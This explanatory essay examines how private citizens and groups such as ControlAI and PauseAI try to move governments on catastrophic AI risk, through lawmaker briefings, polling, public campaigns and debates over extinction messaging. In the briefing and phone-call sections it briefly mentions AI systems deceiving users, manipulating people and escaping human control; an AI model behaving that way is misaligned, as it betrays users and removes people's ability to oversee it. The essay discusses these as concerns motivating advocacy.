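# How Individuals Without Power Try to Change Government Policy on Catastrophic Risk: Private Lobbying, Public Awareness and Talking to Ordinary People

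## What an individual can try to change, and why neglected risks are a special case

A catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill a large share of humanity or end civilisation, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, a large asteroid or the loss of human control over advanced AI. Governments hold most of the tools for reducing such risks. People who hold no office have long tried to get governments to use those tools by writing to lawmakers, briefing officials, collecting signatures, marching and talking to their neighbours. They disagree about which of these methods works.

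Suppose a school bus driver in Dayton, Ohio, believes that AI companies may build systems nobody can control. She has a vote, a phone and some free evenings, but no money to give to candidates and no audience beyond the people she knows. She wants Congress to pass a law requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release. That decision is up to the 535 members of Congress and the president, and she has a vote in choosing four of them.

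### From a conversation to a law

A theory of change is a stated chain of steps from what someone does to the result they want, each of which an outsider could check. The driver's might run like this:

1. She talks to someone about the danger.
2. That person comes to believe that the danger is real and that the government should act.
3. The person does something visible, such as writing a letter, signing a petition or changing a vote.
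4. Officials or journalists notice.
5. A committee holds a hearing, or a member introduces a bill.
6. The bill becomes law.

The link from the first step to the second is persuasion, a change in what someone believes or supports. The link from the second to the third is mobilisation, and many persuaded people never act. If each of the five links held half the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed about one time in thirty. Real links are neither equally likely to hold nor independent (a hearing produces news stories, which produce more letters), so the figure is only an illustration. Writing out the chain helps prevent evidence for one link from being mistaken for evidence for all of them. If viewers of a video tell a pollster that they now worry about AI, that is some evidence for the second step, but it doesn't show whether any of them wrote to Congress.

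Even when a bill passes, it might have passed without the driver and people like her. Whether the law makes anyone safer also depends on what is in it.

### Why governments neglect rare catastrophes

A campaign against a catastrophic risk usually has none of the advantages of a local one. If the driver wanted traffic lights at a dangerous junction on her route, she could point to a child who had been hurt there, join parents on the same street who had the same complaint, and lobby a councillor who could switch the lights on before the next election.

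A neglected catastrophic risk has no recent victim. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) distinguishes rare catastrophes from the "tragedy of the commons", in which many users each have a reason to deplete a shared resource. Societies can learn to stop overfishing because they see the catch shrink, but an extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. Wiener named three mechanisms behind the neglect. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, and for these risks they have none. People also become numb to very large numbers of deaths, so their concern does not grow with the toll. Finally, the threat of later punishment or damages is a weak deterrent when the disaster might leave nobody to impose them. As a result, experts worry more than the public about these risks, whereas the public often worries more than experts about dangers that people have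 lived through.

The benefit of prevention also goes to everyone, which gives nobody in particular enough reason to pay for it. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, put this as an inequality. Let M be the effort that goes into reducing a risk. Then

MSB(M) > MPB(M)

where MSB is the benefit to society of a little more effort and MPB is the benefit to whoever makes it. One country that tightens its laboratory safety protects all the others, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to go first. Future generations have the largest stake, and they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. It would be wrong, though, to put the whole problem down to selfishness towards the unborn. Leigh cited a model by the economist Charles Jones of how much to spend on reducing the extinction risk from AI.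 In its baseline version the answer is more than 8% of national income a year, even when future generations count for nothing. On that model, people alive now would gain from prevention. No single one of them gains enough from their own effort to bother, and the same goes for attention: a voter who spends a month studying pandemics has one vote at the end of it, as before.

Timing also discourages prevention. The costs fall in this year's budget, while the payoff may come decades after the next election, and a minister cannot easily claim credit for a pandemic that never started. Even when a risk has claimed recent victims, governments do not always prepare. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika each gave warning of what a new pathogen could do. Yet in early 2020 many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and the capacity to test.

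Lastly, no organised group is being harmed yet. Patients with a disease form associations, and farmers who lose a subsidy protest in the capital, but the people a future catastrophe would kill do not know who they are. Companies that a safety law would burden already know it and can hire lobbyists now.

Neglect is a strong tendency, but it has exceptions that these arguments from incentives, taken strictly, would rule out. Governments pay astronomers to look for asteroids, for example, even though asteroids have hardly any recorded victims and no angry constituency, and Leigh himself noted that better detection has lowered that risk. Someone like the driver would most want to understand these exceptions.

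### Opinion and salience

Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. The driver's neighbours may all agree with her about AI and still vote based on the price of groceries.

A June 2025 survey shows the gap between worrying about AI when asked and treating it as a priority. The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to press for responsible AI, polled about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Its report *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) found that, when asked about AI, 60% were concerned about it replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with the current rules by three to one. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), whose first two authors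 work for the foundation, reported from the same survey that people who had not been steered towards AI ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The foundation's press release announced a public on the edge of breaking through. The results fit both that reading and the view that AI is a low priority, but an organisation that hopes to mobilise people has an obvious reason to prefer the first.

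American polls from 2026 show the same split between opinion and salience. In October, weeks after a sudden burst of attention to the risk of extinction from AI, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% held that view. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series (2026) measures salience by asking an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In one 2026 reading, 1% gave an answer that Gallup files under the advancement of computers and technology. Economic problems drew 38%, government 26% and immigration 9%, with more than one answer allowed.

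An open question captures only what is already at the front of someone's mind. AI gets more weight in questions that demand less recall. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reported that in a 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The five-year time frame probably raised AI's ranking, because the technology's worst effects lie ahead. In the United States, Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reported that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance but had risen more than any other over the past year. Older surveys, including Seismic's, therefore probably understate how much importance people now give AI, though it remains a low priority in the United States. None of these figures isolates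 concern about catastrophe, since someone who names AI as a top concern may be thinking of a job or an electricity bill.

Politicians act on what they believe voters care about, which may differ from what polls show. In April, Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staffers which issues would matter most to Americans in the November elections, as part of its survey *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Given three choices, 93% picked inflation and the cost of living, and 6% picked AI or data centres. A lawmaker whose advisers think this way sees little electoral danger in leaving the driver's letter unanswered.

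Low salience also gives lawmakers more freedom to follow a well-informed visitor's advice, because few voters are watching. Some campaigners welcome this, although the visitor may instead come from an AI company.

### Who decides what in a legislature

The driver is a constituent, a person who lives in the district a lawmaker represents. A US House of Representatives district has roughly 760,000 people, and a UK House of Commons constituency has around 73,000 registered voters. In either country, she will probably first reach a staffer, an employee who handles letters, research and meetings and may cover a dozen subjects besides hers.

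Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and other members can add their names to it as cosponsors. Cosponsoring takes little effort and commits a member to little, but it is public and dated, so it is often used to measure whether lobbying worked. The bill then goes to a committee, where most bills die. The chair decides which bills get a hearing, where members question witnesses on the record, and which go on to a vote. Members can propose amendments, or changes to the text, in committee and often again on the floor. Both chambers must pass the same wording before the president signs or vetoes the bill. Departments and agencies can also act under existing laws. Each of the fifty states also has a legislature, usually with smaller districts and smaller staffs than Congress, and some of the best experiments on messages from constituents took place in state legislatures.

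In the United Kingdom, the prime minister and other ministers, the politicians who run government departments, sit in Parliament and normally have a majority in the House of Commons. They introduce nearly all the bills that become law, and party managers called whips press their party's MPs to vote for these bills. A backbencher, an MP with no ministerial post, can rarely pass a bill that the government opposes, but can write to a minister, ask questions in the chamber, call for a debate, propose an amendment or sign a public statement. Select committees hold hearings and publish reports, and the government is expected to reply to those reports. Separate committees examine the text of bills. The unelected House of Lords can amend most bills and delay them.

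A campaign can therefore count different things as progress in the two countries. Thirty new cosponsors in Washington may bring a bill closer to a vote, while support from thirty backbenchers in London matters mainly if it changes a minister's mind.

### Where the main views part

Some campaigners think the driver would do most good by spending her evenings explaining the danger to lawmakers and their staff in private, or by supporting an organisation that does. This skips the first three steps of her chain. Others think officials will not act until ordinary people demand it, and that the honest way to build that demand is to tell people about the danger itself, including extinction. A third group also wants a public movement but would start with harms people already feel. Trippenbach and colleagues argue for this, partly because extinction came last in their own message tests. They expect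 anger about jobs and children to lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which could later help protect against catastrophes too. They admit that it might lead only to an age limit on chatbots.

Some sceptics think organised money and elites decide policy regardless of what individuals say. Others fear that speaking up can backfire, for example by turning a risk into a partisan dispute or by making a technology look more attractive to people who want its power.

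Much of this disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether messages from constituents change votes, and whether briefings lead lawmakers to do anything they would not have done otherwise. They disagree about whether people who hear about extinction in ordinary conversation act on it, and whether talking about jobs would have moved them more. It is also disputed whether campaigners put a neglected risk on the agenda or wait, sometimes for decades, until an event puts it there, and how often a campaign harms its own cause.

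### What counts as evidence

Field experiments, which assign a treatment at random in a real setting, give the clearest answers. A researcher might randomly choose half of a state's legislators to receive calls about a bill, then compare the two halves' votes. If 50% of the legislators without calls vote yes and 62% of those with calls do, the difference is 12 percentage points. Because chance decided who received calls, other differences between the halves are unlikely to explain a large gap. But legislatures are small, and with 75 members in each half, chance alone would produce a gap of 12 points or more about one time in seven. Each experiment also covers only one bill, one place and one kind of message, and researchers can't randomly assign some influences, such as a war scare or a ten-year friendship between a scientist and a minister.

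Researchers can also compare many campaigns, successful and failed, to see what the successful ones had in common. These comparisons cover a wider range of real situations, but they can mislead because campaigners choose their targets. If groups prefer to lobby lawmakers who are already inclined to agree with them, lobbying will look more powerful than it is. Failed campaigns also leave less complete records.

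In a historical case, researchers can follow the whole chain from a first conversation to a signed treaty, sometimes with diaries and cabinet papers that show who persuaded whom. No experiment on this subject comes close to that. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the protest marches, so any claim that a treaty would have failed without them rests on judgement.

The remaining evidence is what participants themselves report. A campaigner knows what happened in a meeting that no researcher attended, and a staffer knows which letters reached the lawmaker's desk. But both have reasons to exaggerate the campaigner's influence, since campaigners need donors and staffers like visitors to leave happy. Counting meetings measures effort rather than influence. Private briefings often leave little other evidence because neither side publishes minutes, so traces that outsiders can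 check matter more. These include a cosponsor added the week after a meeting, a phrase from the briefing that turns up in a speech, or a clause that changed between drafts.

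## The case for speaking privately to officials

In a private briefing, someone explains a risk to a lawmaker or the lawmaker's staff and usually asks them for something. People who favour this method think most politicians ignore catastrophic risks because nobody has ever sat down and explained one to them.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work), built its strategy on this idea. The strategy's originator argued in *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026) that most AI policy organisations worry too much about looking respectable, and act as if politicians had weighed the danger and rejected it when most have not heard of it. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, similarly wrote in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that a large majority of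 officials at international bodies had never discussed the danger, though some had and dismissed it.

### Informing an office and showing that a voter cares

A visit or a call can influence a lawmaker in two ways. It can give the office information it doesn't have, which takes a sound explanation, though it hardly matters where the person lives. It can also show that at least one voter in the district cares about the subject, and a constituent can do this without winning an argument or even explaining the subject well.

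Members of the House of Lords have no constituents, so a briefing that persuades one must do so because of what the visitor said or who the visitor was. One expert can inform an office alone, but it takes many people to show public concern. A phone call that an aide only tallies teaches the senator nothing about AI, though it may still matter if enough people call.

A lawmaker is freer to follow an expert's advice when few voters are paying attention to the issue, whereas a constituent's call works by suggesting that voters are watching.

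A constituent who gets a meeting can offer both information and a vote. A bus driver in Dayton who asked for half an hour with her representative's staff could tell them what she had learned about AI, and she would be speaking as a voter in the district. A professional campaigner from Washington would probably explain the subject better but could not vote there.

### A briefing, step by step

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes how she briefs lawmakers. As a policy adviser at ControlAI, she met more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

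She first looked for members who had already shown an interest in AI, which was slow. She then contacted members she had no connection with, and more of them than she expected agreed to a 45-minute briefing. When members didn't reply, she kept writing to them. They receive so many messages that a reply often depends on which one is at the top of the inbox at the right moment, so she did not treat silence as a refusal. She reported that nobody got angry with her and some thanked her. She advised checking Hansard, the searchable record of Parliament's debates, before a meeting to see what the member has said on the subject.

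She opens the meeting with a 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority. If she made the claim that AI could cause extinction herself, the member would ask how, and she would have to prove it with little authority of her own. She hands over the list of signatories, tells the member about Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI scientists, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Members sometimes spot Bill Gates for themselves. The conversation can then turn to why the people building the technology are worried about it.

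Some members suspect the companies of exaggerating AI's power to attract investors. García Martínez calls this a fair concern. She replies that scientists such as Bengio have given the same warning, that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

Many people assume that if an AI system deceives its users, an engineer must have programmed it to. She then explains that engineers write ordinary software line by line, but produce an AI system by feeding large amounts of data into a network, and that inspecting the network reveals little about how it works. She sums this up by saying that AI is "grown, not built". She avoids technical terms and keeps her arguments brief, because members will have to defend any position they take to colleagues and voters. She may compare AI to bridges, medicines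 and aircraft, which must meet safety standards before the public uses them, though she warns that the meeting can drift into a discussion of bridges. If a member says the danger will never materialise, she asks why. One was sure that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk, and she suggests asking such a person whether boards always prevent harm.

She also brings newspaper articles, which members often ask to keep, and a ControlAI and YouGov poll in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. She is not a constituent of most of the people she meets, so she relies on the poll to show them what voters think.

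Then she asks the member to publicly support ControlAI's campaign statement. The statement cites the 2023 warning, asserts that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. One in three of the lawmakers she had met by May 2025 agreed to support it.

By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings. In an update, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she described a parliamentarian who interrupted her explanation to ask for something practical, pointing out that a member could "go home very aware" and have no idea how to help. Since then, she has raised possible next steps earlier in the conversation.

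Before leaving, she asks whether a colleague might be interested, and whether she could get an introduction if she has trouble reaching that person. Meetings with staffers are good practice because staffers ask more questions than their bosses and are franker about what they didn't understand. She keeps about four-fifths of her pitch the same from one meeting to the next and experiments with the rest.

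### Why an office might listen

García Martínez's main explanation is that parliamentary offices lack time. An MP typically has three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituents' problems such as housing or benefits. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some members of the Lords have none. Hardly anyone in these offices can spend a week reading about AI. She estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with it, mostly from using a chatbot for small tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was useful only for mediocre chicken recipes.

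These offices hear about AI from technology companies, which talk mainly about its benefits. Several members and staffers told her it was refreshing to meet someone who talked about the risks. They also liked being able to ask questions they feared were silly.

Congressional offices are larger but seem to have had a similar problem. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, describes about 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit. Akash sent a short mass email to staffers who covered technology, and a surprising number replied. Many had many other priorities and wanted someone to explain what a language model was. They also wanted draft legislation, but Akash hadn't brought any. García Martínez quoted another Washington advocate, who in December 2024 met people from at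 least five offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

Lawmakers have had more chances to learn about AI since then. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control over AI or AI with general, human-level abilities by the summer of 2026, up from a handful in early 2023. That is about 7% of Congress, but a visitor today is less likely to be the first person to raise the subject. An asteroid or pandemic specialist might find offices closer to what García Martínez found in Parliament in 2024.

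Even where nobody has heard of the danger, a single explanation may not be enough. CeSIA's head, who has met many senior officials, said that a 30-minute meeting with a minister's chief of staff who had twenty other priorities could achieve "almost nothing", and recommended repetition, with several people making the same point independently. CeSIA does this kind of work, and its head told readers to discount the argument accordingly. If the argument is right, the originator of ControlAI's plan was too optimistic in treating the problem as one of informing people, and a less expert visitor could be useful as the third or fourth person to raise the subject.

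### Two accounts from citizens

One American with no AI organisation behind them described in an online post how they met their own congresswoman for half an hour and briefed Senate Commerce Committee staff who were writing an AI bill. Like García Martínez, the visitor used quotations from well-known scientists and company heads, simple analogies and specific written proposals, but they turned to superintelligence only after discussing how fast AI was improving and how criminals might misuse it. By the visitor's account, the congresswoman began by calling herself middle-of-the-road on AI and ended by saying she was rethinking that. She said she didn't want humans to become to AI what dogs are to humans. When asked who else was worth meeting, she named a senator and two other members of Congress, and told an aide to arrange introductions.

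The visitor considered this an enormous impact for the time it took. It may have been, but the only evidence is the visitor's own report of a friendly conversation. The visitor was both well prepared and one of the congresswoman's voters, so it is also unclear which mechanism was at work.

A phone call from 2023 comes closer to isolating the value of being a voter. In *I asked my senator to slow AI*, Omid (2023) published the recording and transcript. Omid mentioned several chatbots, warned that such systems could lie, manipulate people and help design biological weapons, and asked Congress to make AI "more expensive and less profitable" through regulations, taxes or lawsuits. Omid named no bill, offered no expert evidence and admitted that the message was inelegant, but argued that this didn't matter because "I just have to convince him that I care." In Omid's account, the senator would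 probably never hear the call, because an aide would add it to a tally, where ten mediocre calls beat one brilliant one. Omid did not report what the senator's office did with the call. The experiments discussed later bear on whether offices really count messages this way and whether the count affects votes.

People who got a meeting and enjoyed it are more likely to write about it than people whose emails went unanswered. García Martínez reported how many members she had met, but not how many she had approached. A less successful account appears in the comments under *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, where a reader who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018 said they did badly because they lacked social skill. Another advocate reported that congressional staff tended to respond to talk of banning or pausing superintelligence research with blank stares and a quick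 end to the meeting. The lawmakers' own accounts are also missing, and the congresswoman might remember the half-hour differently or not remember it at all.

### What nobody else can do for you

Some people who accept that a single meeting achieves little still think they should ask for one, because they can't pay someone else to take their place as a constituent. Someone who wants more research on pandemics can pay a scientist to do it, and probably should if the scientist is better at it. But nobody can hire someone to vote for them, and a paid lobbyist can't speak to an MP as a worried resident of the constituency. They conclude that even people who mainly work in a laboratory or a charity should spend a little time on the political tasks that only they can do.

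A member of effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, argued for speaking privately to officials after meeting an MP for the first time. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, had supplied a draft letter and a briefing on making AI companies liable for damage their systems cause. Three constituents from Oxford went together, expecting ten minutes, and talked with their MP for 45. The MP was sympathetic but made no commitment. The member conceded that the value of the meeting was hard to judge, and that nobody has time to do everything a good citizen ought to do.

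That concession leaves a gap in the argument, because a call that only the driver can make may still not be worth making. A commenter under *I asked my senator to slow AI* guessed that contacting Congress did far more good than voting, but at most a tenth as much as other uses of the same effort, such as finding better ways to explain AI risk to newcomers.

Omid calculated that if a catastrophe would kill all 7.8 billion people, lobbying that delayed it by one day would give them 7.8 billion more days of life in total, or about 21 million years. The calculation leaves out the chance that one call makes the difference. If that chance is one in a billion, a call adds about eight days of life on average, well worth the five minutes it takes. If it is one in a trillion, a call adds about eleven minutes. Nobody can say which figure is closer, and neither includes the possibility that a call does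 harm.

In *A letter to the Senator*, a citizen preparing to meet a senator from Massachusetts doubted that the meeting would achieve much, but saw it as a civic duty that took little effort.

### Objections and replies

Politicians and their staff are polite to visitors, so a warm reception is poor evidence of agreement. The commenter who had worked in Washington thought many staffers got their jobs because they were good at pretending to listen. Neither García Martínez nor Akash disputes that courtesy can mislead, and both look for actions instead, such as a public signature, an introduction to a colleague or a draft bill sent over for comment. Introductions are weaker evidence than they look, since passing a visitor on to a colleague is also a polite way to end a meeting. Judged by actions, Akash's results are much less impressive. Akash counted about four staffers in 50 to 70 meetings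 who cared a lot about extinction risk and were in a position to help with legislation, on a scale where about two in every hundred would be a failure and fifty a triumph. Akash thought finding them was most of the trip's value. Others were sincerely worried but glad to leave the problem to someone else.

A visitor may also convince someone who has little influence over policy. Members of Parliament usually vote as their party leaders wish, and in Congress the members who are easiest to meet often have the least say over which bills advance. ControlAI has spent most of its effort in the UK on backbenchers and peers, while AI companies go to ministers. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) counted at least 530 ministerial meetings for the industry over a little more than a year and about one for ControlAI.

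Supporters of briefings reply that party discipline matters less on a subject so new that the parties have not yet taken sides. Answering readers on the forum LessWrong, García Martínez, posting as leticiagarcia (2025), wrote that a member's background predicted the tone of a meeting better than party did, and that someone who had worked on technology law, for instance, asked different questions. This is a good reason to brief members early, before party leaders commit themselves. The argument is weaker once they have, and she acknowledged that the Labour government was concentrating on AI's economic benefits. A convinced backbencher can then only ask questions and propose amendments.

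The risk a member takes by signing is harder to judge. When ControlAI first showed its statement to some staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez also found the earliest supporters the hardest to win, because they had no colleagues to point to. Both suggest that signing felt risky. But more than 100 parliamentarians have since signed, so the risk may have been smaller than insiders thought.

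The statement's wording helps to keep signing a small commitment. The sentence about extinction reports what scientists and company heads have said, and the demand for regulation is for the government to keep its own promise, which a loyal Labour MP can support without rebelling. ControlAI's detailed proposals at the time included an independent regulator and licences for training the largest models, but signatories did not have to endorse those. lgonza, who belongs to a group that works with ControlAI, rated signing as a high commitment. But the scale's example of a high commitment was publicly backing specific legislation, and the statement doesn't mention a specific bill.

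Some signatories later do more demanding work for the cause. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, reported that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading ControlAI's public push for that recognition. She has put her reputation behind the cause, although as a peer she doesn't face re-election. For an MP, the equivalent would be spending scarce time on the issue or defying the whips over it.

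A reader of García Martínez's first account argued that overstretched offices could hardly justify spending time on AI unless constituents demanded it, and that outside a few circles nobody understood the danger or cared about it. The reader's remedy was a public campaign. García Martínez's later account partly supports this view. After the first 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began introducing her to colleagues and further signatures came more easily. During the same period, more and more constituents were using ControlAI's website to write to their MPs, and she thought their emails had helped.

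## The case for talking to ordinary people, and the dispute over what to tell them

A politician who agrees with a visitor in private may do nothing about it in public. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about superintelligence, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Shortly before the book came out, he reported in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that some members of Congress had praised the book privately but none was yet willing to endorse it.

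People who favour talking to the public think voters can give politicians a reason to act. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (2026), a statement of ControlAI's strategy, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argued that governments seldom take bold positions on their own. Ministers respond to colleagues, relatives, the news, polls and the next election, and can easily ignore a demand from one small faction. Trippenbach and colleagues disagree with ControlAI about what to tell the public, but agree that elites and institutions settle issues few voters care about.

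What a briefing achieves may also fade without public backing. Ministers change jobs, and after COVID-19 much of the political will to prepare for the next pandemic disappeared as life returned to normal. Even a law needs continuing support. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, for example, officials have barely enforced the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

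There is also a moral argument, which would hold even if public campaigns achieved nothing. If companies are putting everyone's life at risk, everyone has a right to know. *Raising the voices that actually count* complains that organisations trying to prevent an AI disaster left ordinary people out for fear of an overreaction.

### Ten drivers in a break room

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose the school bus driver in Dayton works with nine other drivers, and all ten privately worry about AI. Each would sign a letter to Congress, but only if at least three others were going to sign, because nobody wants to look like a crank. Each assumes that the others don't care, so nobody signs.

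Now suppose a pollster interviews all ten drivers and sends each one the results in a sealed envelope. Every driver learns that the other nine are worried too. They may still keep quiet, because nobody knows whether the others have opened their envelopes. A driver who thinks the rest still feel alone will expect them not to sign. If a supervisor instead reads the results aloud in the break room, each driver sees the others hear them. Each can then reasonably expect others to sign, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

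Some people need more company than others before they will act. Ruthenis (2025), in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, used this to model how protests grow. The first protest attracts those who would turn up alone, the second attracts those who needed to see a crowd that size first, and so on. At the depot, one driver might sign alone, a second if one other had signed, a third if two had, and so on up to the tenth. The first signature would then lead to all ten. But if the second driver needed two names, the letter would get only one signature, even though the other nine drivers were as willing as before. Small differences between groups can therefore produce very different turnouts, and a failed petition is weak evidence that nobody cares.

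Ruthenis concluded that campaigners should inform the public before they organise protests, because a protest can't spread among people who have never heard of the danger. Organisers from PauseAI replied that small protests build the organisation that large ones need. Others recalled large demonstrations, such as those against a railway station in Stuttgart, that took place without a long series of small ones first. PauseAI's protests in San Francisco had stayed at about 25 to 40 people. This fits Ruthenis's model, but it could also mean that the cause has little appeal.

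A national poll can work like the sealed envelopes. Most Americans may want AI regulated, but a voter who never sees the poll, or who thinks the neighbours haven't seen it, is as isolated as before. This is one reason campaigners value conversations, public meetings and signatures that other people can see. Miotti and colleagues want lawmakers to sign publicly for the same reason.

### Saying that everyone could die

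Soares advises people to say what they believe about AI, including that it could kill everyone. He thinks listeners adopt the speaker's attitude, so they are more likely to answer seriously if the speaker treats extinction as an obvious and serious problem than if the speaker seems embarrassed to mention it. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern anyone raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that," and described superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

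Soares recommended candour about the danger, not arrogance or certainty. A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, who did not believe the claim in the title of his book, said that people could speak just as plainly about a more moderate view, such as that the risk is real and society should do more about it. Soares himself objected to people who call the risk tiny to sound reasonable when they think it is large.

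His main evidence was the response to the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That surprised him, and it suggests that blunt language need not put serious people off. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and few of the celebrities who got unsolicited emails replied. An endorsement from a retired general is also weak evidence of how ordinary people would react.

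Soares fears that softening the message will lead only to a weaker law. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI bill, to make it explicitly about extinction. They chose a milder approach, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. One drafter concluded that a slightly weaker bill might have survived. Soares pointed instead to politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who described AI regulation as helping China or established companies. He took this as a sign that they had not understood the bill was about preventing extinction. He thought people would find it fishy to warn that everyone might die and then ask for annual reports.

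He acknowledged that both had read the same events as confirming what they already believed. When a commenter asked who would have switched to supporting a stricter bill, Soares said he recalled expecting a blunter one to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate, though he warned that this might be hindsight. The drafter was right that a weaker bill could pass, since California enacted a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It makes leading developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. As Soares had expected, it leaves out much of what he wanted, including independent testing before release.

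ControlAI has another reason for talking only about extinction. The international ban it seeks would mean giving up economic and military advantages, so Miotti and colleagues expect governments to be tempted by half-measures at every stage. They think only people who see the ban as a matter of survival will resist that temptation. ControlAI therefore counts a lawmaker's speech as a success only if it mentions extinction or preventing superintelligence, and counts staff time spent promoting concern about job losses as a failure.

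To reach people who don't follow AI, ControlAI pays for advertisements and works with popular video makers. Its own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while an episode it sponsored of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. ControlAI follows a marketing rule of thumb that people must see a message seven to ten times to remember it.

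ControlAI asks its email subscribers to contact their lawmakers. By April 2026 it had 180,000 subscribers, and about 2% acted on a typical request. With a budget of $50 million a year, it hoped to reach two million. At the same 2% response rate, one email would produce about 40,000 responses, or roughly 90 for each district in the House of Representatives. If the rate fell to 0.2% as the list grew beyond the keenest people, there would be about nine per district, although ControlAI could concentrate its efforts on a few states. In Britain, lgonza credited more than 10,000 emails from subscribers with winning about five to ten parliamentary supporters, or at least a thousand emails per supporter. ControlAI put its chance of securing a ban with $50 million a year at about 10%, based mostly on gut feeling.

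PauseAI relies more on street protests, leaflets and local groups. A volunteer who welcomes its new members estimated that a quarter to a half of the people they met while leafleting had already heard that AI could cause human extinction or were open to the idea. Most of the others did not disagree, but paid much more attention to unemployment, deepfakes or military uses. This is one volunteer's impression of people's interest rather than their action, but it gives some support to both sides of the dispute.

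### Starting with harms people already feel

Trippenbach and colleagues believe that talk of extinction runs into three features of human psychology.

**Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and worldview. Someone who hears that AI could kill everyone may therefore dismiss the message to relieve the anxiety. Many studies support the theory, but Many Labs 4, a project in which several laboratories repeated one of its best-known experiments, found no effect. The theory also fits poorly with Trippenbach and colleagues' own examples of effective messages about death. They think stories about teenagers who killed themselves after using chatbots move the public, and they credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, with changing opinion and policy.

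**Most people underestimate exponential growth.** Something that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years, but people tend to guess much lower. Experiments since the 1970s have repeatedly found this error, including among highly educated people. The error could make a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves feel unrealistic, but it affects only arguments about speed. People don't need to picture a growth curve to understand why a company shouldn't build a machine it cannot control.

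**Lacking a personal point of reference.** People engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. The research behind this, on the self-reference effect, is also solid, but it mostly concerns memory. In a typical experiment, people remember more words from a list if they have asked themselves whether each word describes them. Remembering a word is very different from writing to Congress. Trippenbach and colleagues use the effect to explain why *The Day After* worked, since millions of people in 1983 still remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Ruthenis offered a counterexample from early 2025, when the public readily worried about an asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, though nobody had lived through anything similar. However, that asteroid was far too small to threaten humanity, and it had a date and an official probability, neither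 of which AI has.

Trippenbach and colleagues concede that nobody had tested these mechanisms on messages about AI. The psychology may therefore explain why extinction did badly in their message tests, but it isn't separate evidence that extinction will fail as a message. They also point out that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots, while searches for "AI extinction" remained very low throughout. But public attention to extinction surged about a year later, so low interest in 2025 did not prove that people couldn't become interested.

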